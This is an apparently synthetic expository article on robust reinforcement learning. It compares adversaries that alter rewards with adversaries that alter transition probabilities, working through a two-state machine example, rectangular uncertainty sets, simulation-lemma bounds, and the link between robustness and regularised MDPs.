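# Robustness to changed rewards and to changed transition probabilities in reinforcement learning

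## Markov decision processes and the two kinds of adversary

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with sequential decisions. A program, called the agent, repeatedly takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new situation. It aims to collect as much reward as it can over time. To plan ahead, it needs a model of the reward each action brings and of where each action leads (the dynamics). Either part of the model can be wrong. The rewards may be somebody's rough guess at what they want, and the dynamics may come from a small dataset or from a simulator that differs from the real world.

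Robust reinforcement learning handles such errors by planning for the worst case. The agent maximises the reward it would get if an imagined adversary altered the model, within set limits, to make that reward as low as possible. The adversary is a minimisation inside the agent's maximisation, and need not represent an actual opponent. It may alter the rewards, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another, or both. The mathematics of the first two cases differs a good deal, although they look almost the same when written down.

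### A machine with two states

The usual model of sequential decision-making is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, a transition kernel $P(s' \mid s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The transition kernel gives the probability of each next state $s'$ when action $a$ is taken in state $s$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward $t$ steps ahead has weight $\gamma^t$, so later rewards count for less.

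Suppose a machine is either running or broken. While it is running, the operator can run it fast, which gives a reward of 3 and keeps it running with probability 0.6, or slowly, which gives a reward of 2 and never breaks it. When it is broken, the operator can repair it, which gives no reward and always gets it running again, or leave it broken, which gives a reward of 1. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.5$. These rewards and transition probabilities are the nominal model, $r_0$ and $P_0$, which the agent starts from before any adversary changes it.

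A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value function $v(s)$ is the expected sum of discounted rewards from state $s$ onwards. The value of a state must equal the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the process goes next, which is the Bellman equation:

$$v(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big].$$

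The policy "run fast, repair when broken" gives two equations, $v(\text{running}) = 3 + 0.5\,[0.6\,v(\text{running}) + 0.4\,v(\text{broken})]$ and $v(\text{broken}) = 0.5\,v(\text{running})$. Their solution is $v(\text{running}) = 5$ and $v(\text{broken}) = 2.5$.

The right-hand side of the Bellman equation is an operator that turns one guess at the values into another. It is a contraction because applying it to any two guesses shrinks the largest gap between them to at most $\gamma$ times what it was. It therefore has exactly one fixed point, and repeated application converges to it from any start. Replacing the average over $\pi$ with a maximum over actions gives the equation for the values of the best policy. In the example, the values of the policy above satisfy this equation. Running slowly for one step and then returning to the policy gives $2 + 0.5 \times 5 = 4.5$, less than 5, and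 limping for one step gives 2.25, less than 2.5.

### The return as an inner product

There is a second way to compute the same number, and much of the difference between the two adversaries comes from it. Count how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

$$\mu^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

This is the occupancy measure. Starting from a running machine, the example policy has an occupancy of 5/3 on "run fast" and 1/3 on "repair". The two sum to 2, which is $1/(1-\gamma)$. (Some texts, among them Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, multiply by $1-\gamma$ so that the total is 1.) The return $R$, meaning the expected discounted reward from the start, is then occupancy times reward, summed over all pairs:

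$$R(\pi, P, r) = \sum_{s,a} \mu^{\pi}(s,a)\, r(s,a) = \langle \mu^{\pi}, r\rangle.$$

Here that is $3 \times 5/3 + 0 \times 1/3 = 5$, as before.

The formula is linear in the reward. Cutting the reward for running fast by 0.3 lowers the return by 0.5, and cutting it by 0.6 lowers the return by exactly 1. The kernel enters the formula only through $\mu^{\pi}$. Lowering the probability that a fast machine keeps running from 0.6 to 0.3 lowers the return by 0.56. Lowering it to 0 lowers the return by 1, because the visits change to 4/3 for running fast and 2/3 for repair. The second reduction of 0.3 therefore has a smaller effect than the first. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) points out that the return depends on the kernel through the inverse of a matrix, so it is in general neither linear nor convex in the transition probabilities.

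### The robust problem

Let $\mathcal{U}$ be the uncertainty set, the collection of models from which the adversary may choose. The robust problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{(P,r)\in\mathcal{U}} R(\pi, P, r).$$

A solution is a policy with the highest possible worst-case return across the set of models. If the set contains the true model with probability 95 per cent, the policy earns at least its worst-case return with at least that probability. The two pure versions of the problem fix either the rewards or the transition probabilities at their nominal values and vary the other.

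| | Reward-robust | Transition-robust |
|---|---|---|
| The adversary picks | a reward function $r$ from a set $\mathcal{R}$ | a kernel $P$ from a set $\mathcal{P}$ |
| Stays nominal | the kernel $P_0$ | the rewards $r_0$ |
| Problem | $\max_\pi \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \langle \mu^{\pi,P_0}, r\rangle$ | $\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \langle \mu^{\pi,P}, r_0\rangle$ |
| Effect on the occupancy measure | none | changes it |

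Separating changes to the reward from changes to the transition probabilities relies on the convention that the reward depends only on the state and action. If it also depended on the next state, any change to the transition probabilities would also change the expected reward. In an ordinary MDP, one can average such a reward over next states without loss of generality. Grand-Clément shows that this does not hold in general when the model is uncertain.

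### Rectangular and coupled uncertainty sets

The size of the set matters less for the theory than how its parts depend on each other. Suppose the adversary can lower the machine's rewards by at most 0.6.

- In an (s,a)-rectangular set, the adversary chooses separately for every pair of state and action. It can take 0.6 off each of the four rewards.
- In an s-rectangular set, it chooses separately for every state, but the actions within a state share one limit. It has 0.6 to divide between "fast" and "slow", and another 0.6 to divide between "repair" and "limp".
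- In a coupled set, one limit covers everything. It has 0.6 in total, and what it spends on the running machine it cannot spend on the broken one.

The same definitions apply to transition kernels. Suppose the adversary can shift up to 0.2 of probability towards the broken state, where this limit applies to each state-action pair, to the total for each state, or to the total for the whole machine. The table gives the worst-case return of the policy "run fast, repair when broken", first starting from a running machine and then from a broken one.

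| Uncertainty set | Rewards altered (limit 0.6) | Transitions altered (limit 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 and 2.5 | 5 and 2.5 |
| (s,a)-rectangular or s-rectangular | 3.8 and 1.3 | 4.5 and 2.0 |
| Coupled | 4.0 and 1.8 | 4.62 and 2.18 |

The two rectangular sets give the same result here only because the policy is deterministic, so the s-rectangular adversary can apply a state's whole limit to the one action that the policy uses. The results differ if the operator tosses a coin to choose between fast and slow. The (s,a)-rectangular adversary still lowers the expected reward of each visit to the running state by 0.6, but the s-rectangular adversary lowers it by 0.3, because half of the time the operator picks the action whose reward the adversary has not changed. Randomising can therefore help against an s-rectangular adversary.

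Rectangularity matters because it gives a robust version of the Bellman equation. In the ordinary equation one can choose the best action in each state separately, since a policy is just a list of separate choices, one for each state. In a rectangular set the adversary's options have the same form. It can find the worst rewards and transition probabilities for each state on their own, and the pieces together still make up a model that belongs to the set. So for an s-rectangular set with parts $\mathcal{U}_s$,

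$$v(s) = \max_{\pi(\cdot \mid s)}\ \min_{(P,r)\in\mathcal{U}_s} \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big].$$

The operator is again a contraction with factor $\gamma$. Grand-Clément proves that when the kernel is uncertain and the set is also closed, bounded and convex (it contains every mixture of its members), some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal from every starting state. If the set is (s,a)-rectangular, the minimum moves inside the sum, so the agent only needs to compare the worst case of each action, and a deterministic policy suffices.

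With a coupled set, no single reward function is worst from both starting states. If the machine starts out running, the reward adversary puts its whole 0.6 on "fast", where the occupancy is 5/3. If the machine starts out broken, the occupancies are 5/6 on "fast" and 7/6 on "repair", so the adversary puts everything on "repair". The values 4.0 and 1.8 therefore come from different worst-case models. Applying the robust Bellman equation to the coupled set lets the adversary use the full 0.6 in each state, which gives the rectangular values of 3.8 and 1.3, and these are safe but too pessimistic.

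The best policy can also depend on the starting state. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a single unknown number sets the rewards in two states, and raising it hurts the agent in the first state and helps it in the second. An agent that starts in the second state should always take the safe action there. If the agent is equally likely to start in either state, it should instead choose its action in the second state by a coin toss, because the adversary cannot hurt it in both states at once. Its worst-case return is then 1/4, whereas reasoning about each state separately would give 0.

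Grand-Clément shows that, for a set of possible transition kernels, the robust Bellman equation gives the correct return for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only if the set's convex hull is s-rectangular. Without this condition, even evaluating a fixed policy can be computationally intractable. Reward uncertainty is easier to handle because the return is linear in the reward and one can work directly with the occupancy measure.

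Grand-Clément traces robust MDPs to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave, which already used what are now called (s,a)-rectangular sets. The modern theory dates from 2005, when Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui set out that model with algorithms for several shapes of uncertainty set. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem named s-rectangular sets in 2013 and proved that, in general, an optimal robust policy may need to remember the past. Most of this literature treats the rewards as known and the transition kernel as uncertain. Grand-Clément's notes do the same, and leave uncertain rewards to the last chapter as the "somewhat easier" case.

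### Choosing once or choosing anew

In the robust problem as written, the agent commits to a policy, then the adversary picks one model in response, and that model stays fixed. The adversary could instead pick a model at every step, after seeing the current state.

With a rectangular set and a policy that looks only at the current state, the adversary gains nothing from being able to choose again at every step. Once the policy is fixed, the adversary faces an MDP of its own, in which its "actions" in state $s$ are the members of $\mathcal{U}_s$ and its reward is the agent's loss. In an MDP, the best rule that depends only on the current state does as well as any rule with memory. With a coupled set, the timing does matter. If the reward adversary in the machine example gets a new 0.6 at every step, it uses it on whichever action comes next, and the return from the running machine drops from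 4.0 to 3.8. A shared limit therefore couples the states only if the adversary must commit to its choices at the start.

Committing to one choice can also hurt the adversary, because the agent may find out what it chose. Grand-Clément gives the example of a start state with two actions, one leading to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, after which the process returns to the start. The adversary decides once which action leads where. An agent without memory can do no better than choose between the actions with equal probability every time, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ its worst-case return is about 2.37. An agent with memory chooses at random once, sees which state it reaches, and plays correctly from then on, which raises the worst-case return to about 4.29. Memory no longer helps if the adversary may also choose any mixture of the two transition kernels, because it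 can then make both actions equally likely to lead to either state, leaving the agent nothing to learn. When the adversary changes the rewards instead, the agent cannot detect the change under the usual definition of a policy, which lets it depend on past states and actions but not on the rewards received. Adding the rewards to the agent's history makes detection possible, but for convex, closed and bounded reward sets it does not change the best guaranteed return.

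### Support functions and regularised processes

An explicit adversary means solving a minimisation inside every Bellman update. Often one can solve it once with pen and paper and write the answer down as a penalty. The tool for this is the support function of a set $Z$, the largest inner product between a given vector $y$ and any member of the set:

$$\sigma_Z(y) = \max_{z \in Z}\, \langle z, y\rangle.$$

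Take $Z$ to be a ball of radius $\alpha$ around zero, with distance measured in the ordinary Euclidean way. The member of the ball with the largest inner product with $y$ points in the same direction as $y$ and has length $\alpha$, so $\sigma_Z(y) = \alpha\lVert y\rVert_2$. For $y = (3,4)$ and $\alpha = 1$ that is 5. Now let an adversary move a vector $z_0$ anywhere within the ball around it, so as to make $\langle z_0, y\rangle$ as small as possible. The result is

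$$\min_{z \in Z}\, \langle z_0 + z,\, y\rangle = \langle z_0, y\rangle - \sigma_Z(-y) = \langle z_0, y\rangle - \alpha\lVert y\rVert_2.$$

A nominal term minus a penalty replaces the minimisation. For other norms, the same argument gives a penalty of $\alpha$ times the dual norm of $y$. For instance, if the limit is on the largest change to any one entry, the penalty is $\alpha$ times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $y$.

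Reinforcement learning researchers widely used penalties of this kind well before anyone derived them from an adversary. A regularised MDP is an ordinary MDP whose Bellman equation has a penalty $\Omega_s(\pi_s)$ on the right-hand side, where $\pi_s$ is the list of action probabilities in state $s$ and $\Omega_s$ is a strongly convex function. Practitioners add such terms to make an agent explore more or to keep learning stable. The best known is an entropy term, which favours policies that spread probability across actions and whose weight is called the temperature. Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, observe that a regularised MDP amounts to an MDP with a modified expected reward, but the modification depends on the policy and so cannot be written into the reward function itself.

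The Bellman inequality links the two. Derman and colleagues characterise the robust value function of a policy as the largest $v$ that satisfies $v \le T_{(P,r)}v$ for every model in the uncertainty set, where $T_{(P,r)}$ is the policy's Bellman operator under the model $(P,r)$. When the set is a rectangular ball around the nominal model, the support function reduces these inequalities to one that uses the nominal operator and a penalty. The support function's argument $y$ depends on what the adversary may alter. If it alters the rewards state by state, $y$ is the policy's action probabilities, and if it alters them under a single limit across all states, $y$ is the occupancy measure. If it alters the kernel, $y$ also contains the values of the next states, so the penalty depends on the value function being solved for.

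## How much a changed reward or a changed transition can cost

The harm an adversary can do within a given limit depends on whether it changes the rewards or the transition probabilities. For a fixed policy, a separate formula gives the exact harm in each case.

### A formula for each kind of change

Fix a policy. Let $r$ be the list of its expected rewards in each state, and $P$ the matrix of its probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. The Bellman equation is then $v_P = r + \gamma P v_P$, where the subscript records the kernel. Solving it for the values gives

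$$v_P = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} r.$$

The entry of $(I-\gamma P)^{-1}$ in row $s$ and column $s'$ is the expected discounted number of visits to $s'$ when the process starts in $s$. Every entry is nonnegative, and each row sums to $1/(1-\gamma)$, as the occupancy measure does.

Replacing $r$ with $r'$ changes the values by $(I-\gamma P)^{-1}(r'-r)$. If each reward changes by at most $e$, each value changes by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$.

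Changing the transition kernel changes the matrix being inverted, so the value changes nonlinearly. In the machine example, let $p$ be the probability that a fast machine keeps running. Under the policy "run fast, repair when broken", a running machine has value $12/(3-p)$. This nonlinearity can make exact solutions irrational even in small problems. Grand-Clément gives a transition-robust problem with two states, two actions and rational data in which the best stationary policy takes one action with probability $\sqrt{3}-1$. A reward-robust problem, by contrast, reduces to a linear program when its uncertainty set is a polytope (a bounded set with flat sides), and a linear program with rational data has a rational solution if it has any.

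To compare two kernels $P$ and $P'$, subtract one Bellman equation from the other, then add and subtract $\gamma P' v_P$:

$$v_{P'} - v_P = \gamma P' v_{P'} - \gamma P v_P = \gamma P'(v_{P'} - v_P) + \gamma (P'-P)\,v_P.$$

Collecting the difference on the left gives the sensitivity identity:

$$v_{P'} - v_P = \gamma\,(I-\gamma P')^{-1}(P'-P)\,v_P.$$

The product $(P'-P)v_P$ is the loss from one altered step if the old kernel applies again afterwards. The inverse matrix counts how often the agent takes such a step under the new kernel.

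Lowering $p$ from 0.6 to 0.3 moves 0.3 of probability from a state with value 5 to a state with value 2.5. This reduces the expected value of the next state by 0.75, or 0.375 after discounting. The new kernel gives 1.48 discounted visits to the running state, so the total loss is 0.375 × 1.48, or about 0.56. Lowering $p$ to 0 doubles the loss per visit to 0.75, but visits fall to 1.33, so the total loss is 1 rather than the 1.11 that doubling would give.

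A general bound follows from the identity. Measure the change in each state by the total variation distance $e$, the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is half the sum of the absolute differences, which is the measure that many papers use instead. Moving a share $e$ lowers the average next value by at most $e$ times the gap between the highest and lowest values. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, that gap is at most $R/(1-\gamma)$, and there are $1/(1-\gamma)$ discounted steps in all. Hence

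$$|v_{P'}(s) - v_P(s)| \le \frac{\gamma\, e\, R}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The bounds for rewards and transitions together make up the simulation lemma, a standard tool that goes back to Kearns and Singh's work on exploration. If both the rewards and the transitions are wrong, the two bounds add, as in the version that *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) uses. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, which Chi and colleagues call the effective horizon, appears once in the reward bound and twice in the transition bound. Both kinds of error can recur at every step, but a wrong reward affects only the step where it occurs, while a wrong transition can also affect every step after it.

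### A small chance of falling for good

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, with $\gamma = 0.99$, so its state has a value of 100. A second state has a value of 0 and is absorbing (the agent never leaves it), but the agent never reaches it under the nominal kernel.

Cutting each reward by 0.01 lowers the value of the good state from 100 to 99. If the rewards are unchanged but each step has a 0.01 chance of leading to the worthless state, the value of the good state satisfies $v = 1 + 0.99 \times 0.99\,v$, so it is $1/(1-0.9801)$, or about 50.3. This loss is about fifty times as large as the loss from cutting the rewards.

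Shifting probability from one state to a worse one has the same effect as losing a reward equal to the discount factor times the probability shifted times the gap between the two states' values. Here the gap is 100, so a 0.01 chance of falling has the same effect as losing $0.99 \times 0.01 \times 100 = 0.99$ per step, almost the whole reward. In the machine example the gap is only 2.5, so shifting 0.2 of probability has the same effect as losing $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 2.5 = 0.25$ per step. This is why the transition adversary did less damage than a reward adversary that could take 0.6.

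For the 0.01 chance of falling, the general bound is 99, twice the actual loss. The reason is visible in the identity. The loss per visit really is 0.99, but the new kernel has 50.3 discounted visits to the good state, not 100, since an agent that has fallen cannot fall again. The bound gets worse as the chance of falling grows:

| Chance of falling per step | Value left | Loss | General bound on the loss |
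|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 91.0 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| 0.01 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 99 |
| 0.02 | 33.6 | 66.4 | 198 |
| 0.05 | 16.8 | 83.2 | 495 |

From the third row on, the bound exceeds the 100 that the agent had to lose.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the exact limit. The older proofs let a fresh share $e$ of probability go astray at each step and add the shares up, so after enough steps more than all of it has gone astray. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the two distributions over states. At least a fraction $1-e$ of the overlap survives each step, so at least $(1-e)^t$ remains after $t$ steps, and only the rest can earn 0 where it would have earned 1. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a reward error of at most $\epsilon$, summing over time gives

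$$|v' - v| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon}{1-\gamma(1-e)}.$$

Their proof that no smaller bound holds uses the example above, but also cuts the reward in the good state by $\epsilon$. The chance of falling effectively lowers the discount factor from $\gamma$ to $\gamma(1-e)$, here from 0.99 to 0.9801, which shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 50.

The older bound is the linear approximation to this one for small errors. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr for the claim that simulation bounds of the older kind already depend on the horizon and the errors in the tightest possible way. That claim is correct only in the limit of small errors. When the discount factor is near 1, an error of one or two per cent is too large for the linear approximation to be accurate.

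A bound on the loss for a fixed policy also limits the loss from planning with the wrong model. Lobel and Parr show that the planning loss is at most twice that bound, because the wrong model may overrate the chosen policy and underrate the best one. Suppose the agent in the good state has a second action that gives a reward of 0.9 and always keeps it in that state. Under the nominal model the two actions are worth 100 and 90, so the agent takes the first, which is worth only 50.3 in the altered world. A reward error of 0.01 could not have reversed the ranking, since it changes each value by at most 1. *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process* (2022) opens with a similar pair of models. Their transition kernels are close, but the best policy for one does very badly in the other.

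### Whether one adversary can imitate the other

For a fixed policy, a change of reward can reproduce any change of kernel. Keep the old kernel $P$ and pay the agent

$$\tilde r = r + \gamma\,(P'-P)\,v_{P'}.$$

Inserting $v_{P'}$ into the Bellman equation for this reward gives $\tilde r + \gamma P v_{P'} = r + \gamma P' v_{P'} = v_{P'}$. The equation has only one solution, so the policy has the same value in every state as with the new kernel and the old reward. In the falling example, $\tilde r$ in the good state is $1 - 0.99 \times 0.01 \times 50.3$, about 0.503. An agent that receives 0.503 forever and never falls has the same expected discounted return as one that receives 1 and falls with probability 0.01.

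It might seem that a transition-robust problem is therefore a reward-robust problem in disguise. But $\tilde r$ contains $v_{P'}$, which depends on the policy. Let the agent in the worthless state choose between staying there and climbing back to the good state, with no reward for either. The 0.01 chance of falling has very different costs for a policy that stays down and one that climbs out:

| What the policy does after a fall | Value of the good state | Equivalent reward under the old kernel |
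|---|---|---|
| Stays down | 50.3 | 0.503 |
| Climbs out | 99.0 | 0.990 |

No set of reward functions can reproduce both values. Under the nominal kernel, an agent that starts in the good state never reaches the other state, so the two policies have the same occupancy measure. The worst-case return against a reward adversary depends on the policy only through the occupancy measure, so it must be the same for both policies. Being able to recover after leaving the good state therefore adds nothing to the worst-case return under reward changes, but it adds almost 49 under transition changes. To reproduce the effect of the transition adversary, the reward set would have to change with the policy.

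It is harder to imitate a changed reward with changed transitions than the reverse. To reproduce a change of reward from $r$ to $r'$, a transition adversary would need a kernel $P'$ with $\gamma(P'-P)v_{P'} = r'-r$ in every state. This requires states with different values and enough probability that can be shifted between them, and a model may have neither.

### What each adversary cannot do

If every reward equals $c$, every policy has value $c/(1-\gamma)$ under every transition kernel, so a transition adversary cannot lower the return, whatever its limit. More generally, a transition adversary can never push the return below $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the lowest reward in the model, while a reward adversary with a large enough limit can. Adding the same constant to all rewards does not change how much a transition adversary can lower the return. The changes to a probability distribution sum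 to zero, so the constant cancels and the adversary's effect depends only on differences between values.

The altered numbers must also remain probabilities. A fast machine keeps running with probability 0.6, so an adversary that acts only on that action can remove at most 0.6. The value of the running machine therefore cannot fall below 4, however large the limit.

Some limits restrict the adversary further. A common one bounds the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the nominal one, a measure of difference that is infinite if the new distribution gives any probability to an outcome that the nominal one rules out. In the falling example, the nominal agent stays in the good state with certainty, so no finite Kullback-Leibler limit lets the adversary introduce any chance of falling, and the agent keeps its 100. A designer who fears transitions that never occurred in the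 data can cover them with a limit in total variation, but not with a Kullback-Leibler limit.

A reward adversary has no such constraints on the numbers it chooses, but it cannot make a state unreachable. In the machine example, a transition adversary with a wide enough limit can make every repair fail, so the broken state has zero value for an agent that keeps trying to repair the machine. A reward adversary cannot stop the repair from working, so the agent still collects whatever reward is left for running the machine. A reward adversary also gains nothing by cutting the reward of an action that the policy never takes, because that action's occupancy is zero.

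Some changes of reward lower the return of every policy equally and so have no effect on which one is best. Ng, Harada and Russell described the main family in 1999, under the name of potential-based shaping. Assign any number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to each state. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets out, the new reward is

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along any path, the discounted additions cancel in pairs, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$ for the starting state. Every policy's return therefore falls by the average potential of the starting state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) also derives this shift. Every transition in a loop may carry a positive bonus, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, but an agent gains no advantage by repeating the loop, because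 the discounted sum of the bonuses still reduces to the same term for every policy.

Cutting all rewards by 0.01 when $\gamma=0.99$ is potential-based shaping with a potential of 1 in every state. So an (s,a)-rectangular reward adversary that can lower the reward of every state-action pair by up to the same amount reduces the return without changing the best policy.

The changes need not be the same for every reward. If the running machine has a potential of 1 and the broken one has a potential of 0, the rewards for fast, slow, repair and limp, averaged over the next state, go from 3, 2, 0 and 1 to 2.3, 1.5, 0.5 and 1. The running machine is now worth 4 instead of 5, the broken one is still worth 2.5, and running fast still beats one slow step by 0.5. An adversary that used its budget this way would lower the agent's estimate of the running machine's value without changing the best policy.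 *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* also gives a converse, that any change that depends only on the transition and preserves the best policies in every possible model must be potential-based, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant.

### Rewards that depend on the next state

The shaping term depends on the next state $s'$, and replacing it with its average is safe only if the transition kernel doesn't change. Suppose the machine has the shaped rewards just given, and the adversary makes it break every time it runs fast. With the original rewards, "run fast, repair when broken" and "always run slowly" are now both worth 4. With the averaged rewards they are worth 3.4 and 3, because the averages still include the old 0.6 chance of staying in a state with potential 1 and so overstate the reward for running fast. If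 the shaped reward still depends on the next state, both policies are worth 3 and remain tied.

For rewards of this kind, $r(s,a,s') + \gamma v_P(s')$ replaces $\gamma v_P(s')$ in the sensitivity identity. This sum can vary by at most $R + \gamma R/(1-\gamma) = R/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound on the loss rises from $\gamma eR/(1-\gamma)^2$ to $eR/(1-\gamma)^2$. The relative increase is small when $\gamma$ is near 1. When $\gamma=0$, so that only the immediate reward counts, the bound rises from 0 to $eR$.

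Grand-Clément shows that if only the kernel is uncertain and the uncertainty set is convex and s-rectangular, one can still replace the rewards with their expected values, provided that these vary with the kernel. If the rewards are uncertain too, this replacement can turn a convex set into a nonconvex one, because the expected reward then multiplies two unknowns. In one of his examples, the adversary picks a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, which is both the probability of a transition and the reward for making it, so the expected reward is $\lambda^2$. At $\lambda = 1/2$ the expected reward is 1/4, but a convex set containing both extremes would also have to include an expected reward of 1/2 there.

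This can make even evaluating one fixed policy intractable. Grand-Clément proves this by encoding a known hard problem, finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a network, in the adversary's choice for a single state. The next states are the points of the network, and the adversary's uncertainty set ties the reward for reaching each point to the probabilities of reaching its neighbours. Computing the worst-case return then gives the size of the largest group. The difficulty disappears if rewards depend only on the state and action, or if the adversary chooses rewards and transition probabilities independently of each other and separately for every state-action pair.

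## Reward uncertainty in each state as a penalty on the policy

An adversary that changes only the rewards cannot change which states the agent visits. If the changes it can make are also limited separately in each state, how much it can reduce the reward on one visit depends only on the policy's action probabilities in that state. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, proved that planning against such an adversary is equivalent to planning with the nominal rewards and a penalty on those probabilities.

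### From the uncertainty set to the penalty

Fix a policy $\pi$. Let the adversary add a vector $z$ to the nominal rewards of the actions in state $s$, where $z$ comes from a set $\mathcal{R}_s$ and the choice in one state does not restrict the choice in another. The robust value function is then the largest $v$ for which

$$v(s) \le \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[r_0(s,a) + z(a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P_0(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big]\quad\text{for every } z\in\mathcal{R}_s \text{ and every } s.$$

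The adversary's choice enters only through the inner product $\langle\pi_s, z\rangle$. The inequality holds for every $z$ exactly when it holds for the $z$ that makes this product smallest. The smallest value is $-\sigma_{\mathcal{R}_s}(-\pi_s)$, so one inequality per state replaces the whole collection:

$$v(s) \le T_0 v(s) - \sigma_{\mathcal{R}_s}(-\pi_s),$$

where $T_0$ is the policy's Bellman operator under the nominal model. The right-hand side is again a Bellman operator, with a lower expected reward. It is a contraction, and it preserves order: a larger $v$ gives a larger result. If $v$ satisfies the inequality, applying the operator again and again can only raise it, and the sequence converges to the fixed point. So the fixed point is the largest solution, and the robust value function is the value function of a regularised MDP with penalty $\Omega_s(\pi_s) = \sigma_{\mathcal{R}_s}(-\pi_s)$.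 Derman and colleagues use a more general duality theorem for the middle step, but the definition of the support function is enough.

The penalty is the largest expected cut in reward that the adversary can make on one visit. It does not contain $v$, because the kernel is fixed. Its form depends on how the set limits the adversary. With $n$ actions and a limit $\alpha$:

| Limit on the changes within a state | Penalty per visit | Lowest and highest penalty |
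|---|---|---|
| Each reward changes by at most $\alpha$ | $\alpha$ | $\alpha$ for every policy |
| The absolute changes sum to at most $\alpha$ | $\alpha\max_a\pi(a\mid s)$ | $\alpha/n$ and $\alpha$ |
| The vector of changes has Euclidean length at most $\alpha$ | $\alpha\lVert\pi_s\rVert_2$ | $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$ and $\alpha$ |

The second row explains why the coin-tossing operator lost 0.3 to an adversary with a limit of 0.6. A policy can lower the penalty by spreading its probability in the second and third rows, but not in the first.

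Regularised MDPs require a strongly convex penalty, which guarantees a single best policy. The Euclidean norm is strongly convex on the set of action distributions, but a constant is not. Strict equivalence therefore requires a reward uncertainty set that is round enough to make the penalty strongly convex. The inequality above holds even without strong convexity.

### Two arms

Take a single decision between two arms that pay 2 and 1, and let the adversary move this pair of rewards anywhere within a Euclidean distance $\alpha$. If the agent plays the better arm with probability $p$, its worst-case reward is

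$$1 + p - \alpha\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}.$$

At $p=1$ the slope of this expression is $1-\alpha$. For $\alpha\le 1$ the agent cannot gain by moving away from $p=1$, so it always plays the better arm. For larger $\alpha$, setting the slope to zero gives

$$2p-1 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\alpha^2-1}},\qquad \text{worst case} = \frac{3-\sqrt{2\alpha^2-1}}{2}.$$

| Radius $\alpha$ | Probability of the better arm | Worst case | Worst case if the agent always plays the better arm |
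|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.59 | −1.28 | −2 |

The threshold is 1 because the two arms' rewards differ by 1. If an agent always plays the better arm, the adversary can lower its reward by the full $\alpha$, to $2-\alpha$. As long as that is at least 1, the other arm's reward, switching is no improvement. At radius 2, the adversary does the most harm to the 69 per cent mixture when it lowers the better arm's reward by 1.82 and the worse arm's by 0.82, which leaves both at 0.18.

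In a larger problem too, the agent always takes the same action in a state if that action's value exceeds every other's by at least the radius $\alpha$. In the machine example, running fast is worth 0.5 more than running slowly, and repairing is worth 0.25 more than leaving the machine broken. If both states have the same radius, the nominal policy stays optimal up to a radius of 0.25. Above that, the operator should sometimes leave a broken machine unrepaired.

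If each arm has its own interval, the adversary can take up to $\alpha$ from each, and the worst case becomes $1+p-\alpha$. This is highest at $p=1$ for every $\alpha$, so the agent never mixes. Unequal intervals can change which arm the agent chooses, but it still plays only one. If the better arm could lose up to 1.5 and the second arm only 0.2, their worst cases would be 0.5 and 0.8, and the agent would always play the second arm.

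### The sets behind entropy, KL and Tsallis penalties

Practitioners rarely penalise the norm of the action probabilities. They more often use an entropy bonus, or a Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty that keeps the policy close to a fixed reference policy $d$, as in the training of language models. A third choice is the Tsallis entropy, with which the resulting policy can give some actions zero probability. Derman and colleagues started from these penalties and derived sets of possible rewards that produce them.

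It helps to write $\Delta(a)$ for the cut in the reward of action $a$, so that the altered reward is $r(a)-\Delta(a)$ and a negative cut is a rise. Each of their sets puts a separate upper limit on the cut to each action. At temperature 1, with the state left out of the notation, the limits are:

| Regulariser | Penalty $\Omega(\pi)$ | Largest cut to action $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| Negative Shannon entropy | $\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$ | $\ln\pi(a)$ |
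| KL divergence from $d$ | $\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{d(a)}$ | $\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{d(a)}$ |
| Negative Tsallis entropy | $\tfrac12\big(\sum_a\pi(a)^2-1\big)$ | $-\tfrac12\big(1-\pi(a)\big)$ |

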